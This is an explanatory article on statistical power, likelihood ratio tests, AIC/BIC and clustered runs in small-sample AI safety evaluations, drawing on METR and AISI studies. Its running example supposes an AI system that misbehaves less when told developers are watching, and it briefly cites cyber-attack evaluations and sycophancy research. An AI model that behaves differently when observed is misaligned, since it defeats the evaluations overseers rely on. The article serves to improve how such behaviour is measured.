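# Statistical Power and Model Selection in Small-Sample Safety Evaluations of AI Systems

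## What evaluators fit to their results, and what counts as a small sample

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, so that a developer or government can judge the risks of using it. The raw results are mostly counts of attempts at a task and of successes or lapses. To draw conclusions from these counts, evaluators fit a statistical model, which is a description of how the results arise that contains a few unknown numbers. (AI engineers also call the AI system itself a model, but statisticians use the word only for the description.) Several models can usually account for the same counts, and statisticians call the choice among them model selection. The choice is harder with less data, and safety evaluations often rest on a few dozen tasks, a handful of attempts at each, or about ten AI systems released one after another.

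Suppose an evaluator tests an AI system on the same scenario 40 times. In 20 runs, the evaluator states in the prompt that the developers are watching, and the system misbehaves in 2. In the other 20, there is no hint of an observer, and it misbehaves in 6. The evaluator can report one rate of misbehaviour, 20%, or two rates, 10% and 30%. The choice matters because two rates would mean that the system behaves better under announced observation, which would cast doubt on its good behaviour in any openly announced test.

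Each report corresponds to a model. The one-rate model has one parameter (a number to estimate from the data), which is the probability $p$ of misbehaviour in any run. The two-rate model has two parameters, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Statisticians compare such models by their likelihood, the probability of the actual results under a given model with given parameter values. The one-rate likelihood is $p^8(1-p)^{32}$, which peaks at $p = 0.2$. The two-rate likelihood is $p_1^2(1-p_1)^{18}\,p_2^6(1-p_2)^{14}$, which peaks at $p_1 = 0.1$ and $p_2 = 0.3$. The second peak is about 3.7 times as high as the first.

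Setting $p_1 = p_2$ turns the two-rate model into the one-rate model, so the two-rate model can always fit at least as well, and it nearly always fits better. Statisticians call two models nested when fixing some parameters of the richer one yields the simpler one. Since the richer model never fits worse, a better fit alone is no reason to choose it, and the analyst needs a rule for how much better is enough. The usual test, at the usual 5% threshold, requires a likelihood ratio of about 6.8, so here it keeps the single rate. But if the true rates are 10% and 30%, the test detects the difference only a little more than one time in three with 20 runs on each side. The probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists is called its statistical power.

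An analyst who reports two rates when observation makes no difference is overfitting, because the extra parameter describes chance variation in the sample. If observation does make a difference, reporting one rate is underfitting, because it leaves out a real feature that matters for the question. With 40 runs, underfitting is easy to do and hard to notice, since a test with too little power to find a difference gives the same result as a test of a system that has none.

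### The time horizon and its curve

The most closely studied statistical model in AI evaluation comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sought a measure of capability that would work for both weak and strong AI systems. They timed skilled professionals on software tasks lasting from about a second to many hours, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and scored each run as a success or a failure. From these results they estimated each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. For OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest systems of early 2025, the estimate was about 110 minutes.

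The estimate comes from a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve along which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task and $h$ is the system's 50% horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how sharply success drops around that point. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI system by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that large groups of similar tasks do not dominate the fit.

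The curve's two parameters determine everything else about it. For instance, the 80% horizon is $h$ multiplied by $(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so a slope of 1 puts it at a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of 1 or a little less. METR has acknowledged in a note on the method's limitations that a system that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has no separate parameters for its top and bottom.

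*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon without the logistic formula. The horizon is the human time $t$ at which the system's probability of success, averaged over all the tasks in some population that need time $t$, falls to one half. The logistic curve is one guess about how that average changes with $t$, and several statisticians have proposed others.

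### Runs, tasks, families, systems

METR's current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. An AI system typically attempts each task about eight times, for a total of about 1,800 runs. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes, or roughly three to twelve hours. That interval seems wide for 1,800 runs mostly because the number of runs is the wrong measure of sample size.

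When a claim is about one task, the sample size is the number of runs on that task. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expected the attack to take a human 20 hours. An exact 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Another 90 attempts would narrow this interval a great deal but would provide almost no information about the model's success rate on other networks.

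For a claim about a system's general ability, the sample is the set of tasks, and repeated runs on the same tasks are a poor substitute for more tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given the curve's probability of success. Once a few runs have shown whether a system's results on a task are consistent or mixed, further runs usually add little information.

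Tasks can also overlap. One of METR's task families consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a system that manages one size will probably manage the next. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how such overlap affects the precision of scores on a school mathematics benchmark whose problems are variants of templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. In the second case, an ordinary 95% interval, calculated as if the problems were unrelated, contained the true score about half the time.

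Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this loss. With $m$ problems per source and a correlation $\rho$ between problems from the same source, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. At Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for $\rho$, ten variants of one template give about as much information as 1.3 unrelated problems. For coding tasks from the same software repository, Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.03, so 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. The earlier *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives real cases where standard errors that allow for related questions are more than three times the naive ones.

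Experiments on behaviour have the same structure. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) includes an experiment of 600 runs, with 30 tasks each run on five random seeds under four conditions. Besides comparing the runs pair by pair, the analysis averages the differences within each task and tests those averages, which gives a sample of 30. That sample size is more relevant if the conclusion is to cover security tasks in general.

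Sometimes, though, an evaluator cares only about the tasks at hand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy arises only because a system may answer the same question differently each time, and more runs reduce it. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be included in the set. Two AI systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on the same data.

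For a claim about a trend, the sample size is the number of AI systems. METR plots each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The original study had 12 frontier systems (those at or near the best of their time) spread over six years. Only seven dated from 2024 and 2025, so Kwa and colleagues reported low confidence in a separate trend for those two years. The January 2026 update re-estimated 14 systems, 11 of them at the frontier. Extra tasks make each system's horizon more precise but don't add data points to the trend. An unusually hard selection of tasks lowers every system's horizon together, so it affects the slope less than the individual horizons. Still, 11 points are few for estimating a change in slope. AISI's trend work also relies on a small sample, as *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*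 compares seven systems released over eighteen months.

### Why the samples stay small

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) defines a small evaluation as one with fewer than 100 items and lists the shortage of statistical guidance for such evaluations as a gap in the field. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but whether a sample is small also depends on what the evaluator wants to detect, and even a large test set can be too small when the behaviour is rare. For an AI system that gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a halving of the rate with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each of the two versions being compared. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 400, which gives a power of about 19%. None of the eight test sets the paper compares reaches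 80% power at that starting rate, though half of them do at 8%.

AISI paid about $10 on average, and never more than $60, for a run of up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that AI systems read and write), so computing costs are less of an obstacle than one might expect. But each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same absolute amount, so measuring what a system can do on a hard task quickly gets expensive, and evaluators tend to do fewer runs as the runs get longer. On AISI's simulated network attack, some older systems had 15 runs at 10 million tokens and five at 100 million.

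People's time is scarcer. The original METR study used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, for 170 tasks. Professionals often fail at the longest tasks, and METR's method doesn't use times from failed attempts. The newer suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR calls building tasks and timing people on them "both super expensive" and says it has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters in the curve. Evaluating a new AI system takes another week or two, partly because staff have to check suspicious successes for cheating. METR now makes six runs per task and skips some releases.

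Meanwhile, the useful part of the sample shrinks, because a task that every new system solves cannot distinguish between those systems. By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR (2026) noted in March that this was making its results more sensitive to choices of analysis. Evaluators can eventually pay for longer tasks, but they cannot increase the number of frontier systems from 2024.

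### Predicting well and describing what is true

Analysts fit models for two purposes that can call for different models, so an analyst may not always want the true model.

If the true rates in the 40-run example are 15% with an announced observer and 25% without, the two-rate model is correct. Estimating each rate from its own 20 runs gives a typical error (the root of the mean squared error) of about 8.9 percentage points. Pooling all 40 runs biases each estimate by five points, toward 20%, but the pooled estimate varies less, so its typical error is only about 8.0 points. The false model therefore forecasts the two rates better overall. With 200 runs per condition, the two-rate model does better, with an error of roughly 2.8 points against 5.4 for the one-rate model. With 20 runs per condition and rates around 20%, the two models break even at a gap of about 12 or 13 points, so pooling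 can give the better forecast even when the gap is 10 points, which a safety team would want to know about.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) divides the expected squared error of a prediction into irreducible noise, the squared bias that comes from a wrong model, and the variance that comes from estimating parameters with limited data. Researchers who want to explain a process try to eliminate the bias, while those who want to predict try to reduce the total and may accept some bias in exchange for less variance. In linear regression, leaving out $q$ real predictors improves prediction exactly when $q$ times the noise variance exceeds the variation that only those predictors can account for. Noisy data, weak effects, small samples and strongly correlated predictors all make this more likely.

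For example, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the others, and scored its predictions for the missing family. A single slope shared by all AI systems predicted better than a separate slope for each, which METR attributes to the noise in estimating so many slopes. This result is a good reason to use a shared slope when forecasting results on new families, but much weaker evidence that reliability falls off with task length at the same rate in every system.

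Prediction and explanation are arguably closer aims than this. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) argues that a model that predicts poorly is more likely to have missed something about the underlying process. It defends predictive performance as a guide to explanation within a family of Bayesian regression models that already respect the causal structure. This is a sensible way to choose a model when there is plenty of data, but it is less reliable with 40 runs. If the AI system's true misbehaviour rates are 15% when an observer is announced and 25% when none is, comparing predictions will on average favour a model with a single rate for both conditions, even though the rates differ.

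## How often a likelihood ratio test finds a real difference

The standard test for choosing between nested models is the likelihood ratio test. In the 40-run example, the two-rate model's likelihood peaked about 3.7 times as high as the one-rate model's. The test uses twice the natural logarithm of that ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio statistic:

$$W = 2\,(\ell_{\text{two}} - \ell_{\text{one}})$$

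Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of each model's highest likelihood. In the example, $W$ is 2.59.

To judge whether 2.59 is large, the analyst must know what values of $W$ chance alone produces. *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses* (Wilks, 1938) proved that if the simpler model is true and the sample is large, $W$ follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters. With one extra parameter, this is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, which exceeds 3.84 (1.96 squared) 5% of the time. An analyst using a 5% test therefore adopts the second rate only if $W$ is above 3.84. At 2.59, the p-value is 0.11.

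### From the statistic to its power

Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, derive Wilks's result in a few lines. Close to its peak, a log-likelihood curve looks like a parabola. If the peak is at the estimate $\hat\theta$ and the curvature there is $j$, the curve has dropped by about $\tfrac{1}{2}j(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^2$ at the value $\theta_0$ that the simpler model assumes. Doubling the drop gives

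$$W \approx j\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^2$$

In a large sample, the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true value, with variance $1/j$. So $W$ is the squared distance between the estimate and $\theta_0$, measured in standard errors. If $\theta_0$ is the true value, that distance is a standard normal variable $Z$, and its square has a chi-square distribution.

If the true value is some distance from $\theta_0$, say $\sqrt\lambda$ standard errors, then $W$ behaves like $(Z+\sqrt\lambda)^2$. This is the noncentral chi-square distribution, and $\lambda$ is its noncentrality. The test detects the effect when $Z+\sqrt\lambda$ lands above 1.96 or below −1.96, so

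$$\text{power} = \Phi(\sqrt\lambda-1.96)+\Phi(-\sqrt\lambda-1.96)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Each independent run adds the same expected amount of curvature, so $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of runs. A power of 80% takes a $\lambda$ of 7.85, which puts the truth 2.8 standard errors from $\theta_0$.

The US Geological Survey's *Model Comparison Power Analysis* explains a convenient method for approximating $\lambda$ and traces the method to a 1987 manual on fish survival experiments. The analyst takes the counts that the richer model predicts on average, fits both models to those counts as if they were data, and calculates $W$, which is approximately $\lambda$.

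Suppose the true rates of misbehaviour are 10% and 30%, with $n$ runs per condition. The expected counts are $0.1n$ lapses in one condition and $0.3n$ in the other. Dividing each log-likelihood by $n$ gives

$$\text{two rates: } 0.1\ln 0.1+0.9\ln 0.9+0.3\ln 0.3+0.7\ln 0.7=-0.9359$$

$$\text{one rate: } 0.4\ln 0.2+1.6\ln 0.8=-1.0008$$

The difference is 0.0649, and doubling it gives $\lambda \approx 0.13n$. With 20 runs per condition, $\lambda$ is 2.59 and its square root is 1.61, so the power is about $\Phi(-0.35)$, or 36%. With 50 runs, $\lambda$ is 6.49 and the power is $\Phi(0.59)$, or 72%. With 100 runs, $\lambda$ is 12.97 and the power is $\Phi(1.64)$, or 95%. An evaluator who wants 80% power needs 61 runs per condition.

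These figures apply only to rates of 10% and 30%. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* points out, a test has as many levels of power as there are effect sizes of interest, so calling a study "underpowered" means little until the critic names an effect. The same calculation for narrower and wider gaps gives:

| True rates | Power, 20 runs per condition | Power, 50 runs | Power, 100 runs | Runs per condition for 80% power |
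|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | 12% | 24% | 43% | about 250 |
| 10% and 30% | 36% | 72% | 95% | 61 |
| 5% and 35% | 70% | 98% | over 99% | 26 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs.

### What "not significant" means

With 20 runs per condition and true rates of 10% and 30%, the test gives a non-significant result 64% of the time. If the rates are equal, it does so about 95% of the time. If the two cases were considered equally likely beforehand, a non-significant result should therefore raise the probability of equal rates from 50% to about 60%. With 100 runs per condition, it would raise that probability to 95%.

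A non-significant result therefore means only that the data did not rule out the simpler model, not that the simpler model is true or fits as well as the richer one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, note that this distinction matters most where a missed effect would do harm, and give product safety as an example. The conventional test guards against false positives, but a safety evaluator often has more reason to worry about missing a real effect.

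### Interactions need far more data

Evaluators often want to know whether an effect differs between AI systems. Suppose a developer tests an older and a newer version of a system, each with and without an announced observer, and asks whether the observer changes the newer version's behavior more. Statisticians call the difference between the two versions' changes an interaction, and the average change across both versions a main effect.

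Let $N$ be the total number of runs, split evenly over the four combinations, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single run's result. The main effect compares two averages of $N/2$ runs each, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction combines four averages of $N/4$ runs each, and the same calculation gives a standard error of $4\sigma/\sqrt N$, twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the data to detect with the same power. An interaction half as large takes sixteen times the data, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explained in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

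In the running example, 122 runs in total give 80% power to detect a main effect of 20 percentage points. If announcing an observer lowers misbehaviour by 10 points in the older version and 30 in the newer, the interaction is also 20 points, but detecting it with the same power takes about 490 runs. If the effects are 15 and 25 points, the interaction is 10 points and detecting it takes about 1,950 runs. With 122 runs, the power to detect the interaction is about 29% in the first case and 10% in the second.

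Commenters questioned whether interactions are usually half the size of main effects, and Gelman describes that ratio as a starting point. In a 2023 post of the same title, he adds that detecting the interaction takes no extra data if the effect is zero in one group and 40 points in the other, because the interaction is then twice the main effect. That case may be fairly common in safety work, since developers retrain systems to remove unwanted effects. But the developer has usually measured the original effect on one system alone, which changes the comparison. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, works through this situation. If 61 runs per condition gave 80% power to find the original effect, the same number per condition gives only 51% power to show that retraining has eliminated it. If retraining removes only 70% of the effect, the evaluator needs four times as many runs per condition,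 or about 1,000 in all.

Testing whether two versions react differently to being watched requires an interaction test, not a comparison of their separate verdicts. Suppose the older version misbehaves in 2 of 20 runs with an observer and 6 of 20 without, and the newer version in 2 of 20 and 8 of 20. The newer version's difference is significant ($W$ = 5.06) and the older version's is not, so an evaluator might report that only the newer version reacts to being watched. But the gaps of 20 and 30 points differ by 10, and the standard error of that difference is about 18 points. Data Colada lists comparing verdicts among the reasons so many small interaction studies appear to succeed.

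### Where the chi-square approximation fails

Wilks's result holds for large samples, and 20 runs per condition is not large. The approximation of power happens to be very accurate for the running example, where going through all 441 possible pairs of counts gives an exact power of 36.6%. It is less accurate for false positives. If both true rates are 20%, the test finds a difference 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. If both are 10%, it does so 8.5% of the time, mainly because 0 lapses against 3 is already enough to count as a difference, with $W$ = 4.40. (Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives that result a p-value of 0.23.) If both are 1%, the test almost never finds a difference. The approximation therefore favours the richer model when the behaviour is moderately rare and the simpler one when it is very rare.

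More complicated models can also change the power. *On Power and Sample Size Calculations for Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Shieh, 2000) chose sample sizes that should have given logistic regressions 80% power, then simulated 5,000 datasets for each. The actual power was between 77% and 83% when the outcome occurred 15% of the time, and between 72% and 84% when it occurred 2% of the time. In the 2% case, the power was above or below 80% depending on the predictors.

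#### Zero counts

Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no results, models the log-odds of a rate, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. If a system never misbehaves in one condition, the estimated rate there is zero and its log-odds are minus infinity. The likelihood keeps rising as the estimated log-odds fall, so there is no best finite value, a problem called separation. Software typically stops at a large negative estimate and reports an enormous standard error.

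The choice of test then matters a great deal. The Wald test, which most software prints by default, divides an estimate by its standard error. With 0 lapses in 20 runs against 3 in 20, it gives a p-value near 1 and strongly favours the simpler model, while the likelihood ratio test favours the richer one. Demidenko shows that the power of these two tests and a third, the score test, differs in logistic regression even when the estimates are finite, and disputes the view, often found in textbooks, that the three are equivalent in large samples.

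A common remedy is a penalty that David Firth proposed in 1993. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix (a measure of how much the data reveal about the parameters) to the log-likelihood. This term becomes very negative as a rate approaches zero, which keeps the estimate finite. For a simple comparison of two conditions, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a lapse and half a clean run to each condition. The odds of misbehaviour become 0.5 to 20.5 in one condition and 3.5 to 17.5 in the other, so the odds ratio is 8.2 rather than infinite. An approximate 95% interval still runs from about 0.4 to 170, because the penalty can't supply the information missing from the data.

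#### Testing whether a variance is zero

An evaluator might also ask whether an effect varies across scenarios. A standard model gives each scenario its own effect, drawn from a distribution with some variance, and the simpler model sets that variance to zero. Because a variance cannot be negative, zero is on the boundary of the possible values, where Wilks's proof does not apply.

*On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio* (Chernoff, 1954) gives the test's distribution at a boundary in a related problem, and *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Self and Liang, 1987) extends the result to cases like this one. When the true variance is zero, the scenarios differ by less than chance predicts in about half of all samples. The best estimate of the variance is then exactly zero, the two models coincide, and $W$ is zero. In the other half, $W$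 follows the ordinary chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The correct 5% threshold is therefore 2.71. An analyst who uses the ordinary threshold of 3.84 has a false-positive rate of only 2.5% and loses power. When the ordinary test has 36% power, the corrected one has 49%. For two independent parameters that are both on the boundary, the correct threshold is about 4.2 instead of the usual 6.0.

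The same lower threshold applies to a comparison of two rates if the evaluator decides in advance to test for a difference in only one direction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a one-sided test to estimate that detecting a drop in the rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per version. A two-sided test needs 4,670.

Brazzale and Mameli remark that practitioners tend to ignore boundaries and proceed as usual. For a single variance, this leads them to add it too rarely, but in other boundary problems the usual test can find a difference too often. Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin (2025), in *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic*, cite earlier work showing that the usual thresholds can be too low when a parameter not being tested is also on its boundary. The thresholds can also be too low for mixtures. An analyst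 who asks whether results come from one group or two is testing whether the second group's share is zero, and if it is, that group's other parameters have no meaning. Koen (2026), in *Statistical Issues Often Overlooked when Analyzing Astronomical Data*, simulated 10,000 samples from a single group and found that the correct 5% threshold was 15.33. The usual chi-square threshold for six extra parameters is 12.59, so the usual test would have found a second group too often. Koen adds that AIC and BIC, which are based on the same likelihoods, have the same problem.

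In all of these cases, an analyst can replace the formula with simulation by generating many datasets from the simpler model, fitting both models to each, and taking the threshold from the resulting values of $W$. Simulation is especially worthwhile when there are only a few scenarios or task families, because the half-and-half result for a variance assumes many independent groups.

#### Repeated runs counted as independent

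The likelihoods so far multiply the probabilities of individual runs, which is correct only if the runs are independent. Treating repeated runs of a scenario as independent tends to inflate $W$, roughly by the design effect from survey statistics, $1+(R-1)\rho$, where $R$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between them.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured that correlation by running 16 AI systems five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median $\rho$ was 0.744, which gives a factor of about four. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 scenarios five times each in each condition, for 100 runs per condition, and uses different scenarios in the two conditions. If the true rates are equal and the correlation is this strong, a test that treats all the runs as independent will find a difference about 33% of the time instead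 of 5%.

Using the same scenarios in both conditions helps because differences in difficulty cancel out. A test that ignores this pairing can even be too cautious, unless the effect varies widely between scenarios. Whether a test is too cautious also depends on what the claim covers. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals from pooled runs were about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the 99 problems tested. Claims about behaviour in deployment nearly always extend to new scenarios, so the usual danger is finding differences that aren't there.

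*Mind the GAP* (2026) shows how an evaluation can check for this. The study tested whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with tools. It pooled three runs of each configuration, acknowledged that this made its tests too liberal, and repeated the tests with one randomly chosen run per configuration. Of the 16 significant comparisons, 13 remained significant. The other three had the smallest effects and may have lost significance simply because the smaller samples had less power.

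The standard correction, which calculates standard errors from whole groups of related runs, also needs a fair number of groups. Qiu cites work showing that these standard errors are too small when there are few groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in AI systems, a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups, and the conventional minimum is about 50 groups.

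### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

Low power also tends to inflate the differences that a test does find. If the system misbehaves in 2 of 20 runs with an announced observer, it must misbehave in at least 8 of 20 without one for the difference to be significant, a gap of at least 30 percentage points. The true gap in the running example is 20 points, so a sample that matches the true rates fails the test, and the samples that pass mostly overstate the gap. Averaged over all possible significant results, the estimated gap is about 32 points, or 1.6 times the true gap. With 100 runs per condition, nearly every sample passes and the average overestimate falls to about 3%.

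*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem below 50% power. At 10% power, the level for the half-sized interaction above, significant estimates are on average more than three times too large. Below that, they also have an appreciable chance of having the wrong sign. The paper's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. Earlier research on births suggests that any real difference is well under one point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would overstate the effect 25-fold on average.

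*Powerful Myths* argues that significant results from small evaluations can still be real evidence that an effect exists, and the running example supports this. With 20 runs per condition, a significant result is about seven times as probable if the true rates are 10% and 30% as if they are equal. But readers should distrust the size of the estimate. A safety team that plans its next evaluation around a 32-point gap will use too few runs.

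Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating the exaggeration ratio both before and after a study, using a plausible effect size from outside the data. Such an effect size is hard to find, particularly for AI systems that are only a few months old. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised that Gelman described the calculations as mainly rhetorical and not something he would use in practice. These calculations are probably more useful for warning about a type of design than for correcting a particular estimate.

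### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, analysts sometimes calculate the test's power by assuming that the true effect equals the estimate. Hoenig and Heisey showed that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. In the 40-run example, where the observed rates are 10% and 30%, the p-value is 0.11 and the observed power is 36%. Any other comparison of this kind with the same p-value would have the same observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%.

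Using observed power to interpret a null result leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose two evaluations each have 20 runs per condition. The first finds 2 lapses in one condition and 7 in the other, and the second finds 4 and 5. Neither difference is significant. Observed power is 49% in the first evaluation and 7% in the second, so an analyst who trusts a null result more when observed power is high would conclude that the first gives better evidence of equal rates. It gives worse evidence, because its observed rates are further apart.

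AI researchers still report such figures. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI systems' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found a highly significant difference of 12.8 points. Its appendix reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for this difference, which adds nothing to the test result. The same appendix handles a nonsignificant result well. It describes a correlation across six AI systems, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to 0.70, as inconclusive and includes a calculation that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 systems. That calculation is useful because it uses a correlation chosen as worth detecting rather than the one observed.

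Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that researchers apply a double standard, because power calculations made before a study often rely on earlier estimates that are just as uncertain. This is a good reason to plan for a range of effects, including the smallest that would change a decision, but it doesn't justify using observed power to interpret a null result. Hoenig and Heisey recommend a confidence interval instead. In the 40-run example, the 95% interval for the increase in misbehaviour when no observer is announced runs from about −4 to 44 percentage points. It includes zero, which is why the test kept the single rate, but it also includes a 40-point increase.

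## How AIC, BIC and cross-validation choose when data are few

Many analysts choose between models with a score instead of a significance test. The common scores combine a model's highest likelihood with a penalty for each parameter, and the analyst keeps the model with the lowest score. For nested models, using one of these scores is equivalent to running a likelihood ratio test with a particular threshold, and in small samples the thresholds differ a great deal between scores. The procedure can look more neutral than a test because the analyst sets the significance level only implicitly, by choosing a score.

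### Three scores and their aims

Let $k$ be the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $\ell$ the logarithm of the model's highest likelihood. The three most common scores are

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ell$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ell$$

Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in 1973 to estimate how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source. A model fits the data used to estimate its parameters better than it will fit new data, and Akaike showed that in large samples this inflates the log-likelihood by about 1 per parameter. AIC subtracts this excess from the log-likelihood and multiplies the result by −2. In 1989, Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai showed that the excess is larger in small samples and proposed AICc, which adds a correction term that is exact for linear regression with normal errors. With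 $n$ observations and $k$ estimated parameters, the term shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows and is undefined when $n$ equals $k+1$.

BIC, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, instead aims to find the model that is most probably true. A Bayesian analyst calculates the probability of the data under each model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. The ratio of two such averages, called the Bayes factor, is how much the data should shift the odds between the models. BIC approximates this calculation without requiring the analyst to state which values seemed plausible.

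In the 40-run example, with 2 lapses in 20 runs against 6 in 20, AIC favours the two-rate model by 0.59 and AICc favours it by 0.37, but BIC favours the single-rate model by 1.10. The BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.7 in favour of a single rate, so an analyst who reports only that BIC selected one rate omits how weak the preference is.

### The tests behind the scores

Subtracting the richer model's AIC or BIC from the simpler model's gives the likelihood ratio statistic $W$ minus a constant. If the richer model has $d$ extra parameters, AIC selects it when $W$ exceeds $2d$, and BIC selects it when $W$ exceeds $d\ln n$. *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion* remarks that AIC users often overlook this connection to the likelihood ratio statistic.

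For one extra parameter, $W$ exceeds 2 by chance about 16% of the time, so AIC acts like a test at the 16% level whatever the sample size. BIC acts like a test at the 8% level with 20 observations, 3% with 100 and 0.9% with 1,000. It matches the conventional 5% test at about 47 observations and is more lenient with fewer.

The power formula for the likelihood ratio test works for any threshold. The table applies it to true rates of 10% and 30%, and also shows the false alarms each rule would produce if the rates were equal. In BIC, $n$ is the total number of runs in both conditions.

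| | 20 runs per condition | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC finds the difference | 58% | 87% | 99% |
| 5% test finds it | 36% | 72% | 95% |
| BIC finds it | 38% | 66% | 90% |
| AIC false alarms | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5% test false alarms | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| BIC false alarms | 5% | 3% | 2% |

These are large-sample approximations. An exact calculation over every possible pair of counts, with 20 runs per condition, gives 62% for AIC and 41% for BIC. If both true rates are 20%, the exact false-alarm rates are 18% for AIC and 7% for BIC.

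AIC finds more real differences than the test does only because its threshold is lower, which also produces more false positives. An evaluator who applies it to 30 scenarios in which observation makes no difference should expect about five false alarms. *Performance evaluation of survival regression models in analysing Swedish dental implant complication* repeats the advice to prefer AIC when a missed effect would mislead more than a false positive, and BIC otherwise. By that standard, AIC suits a first screen for dangerous behaviour, provided the evaluator follows up each alarm with new runs.

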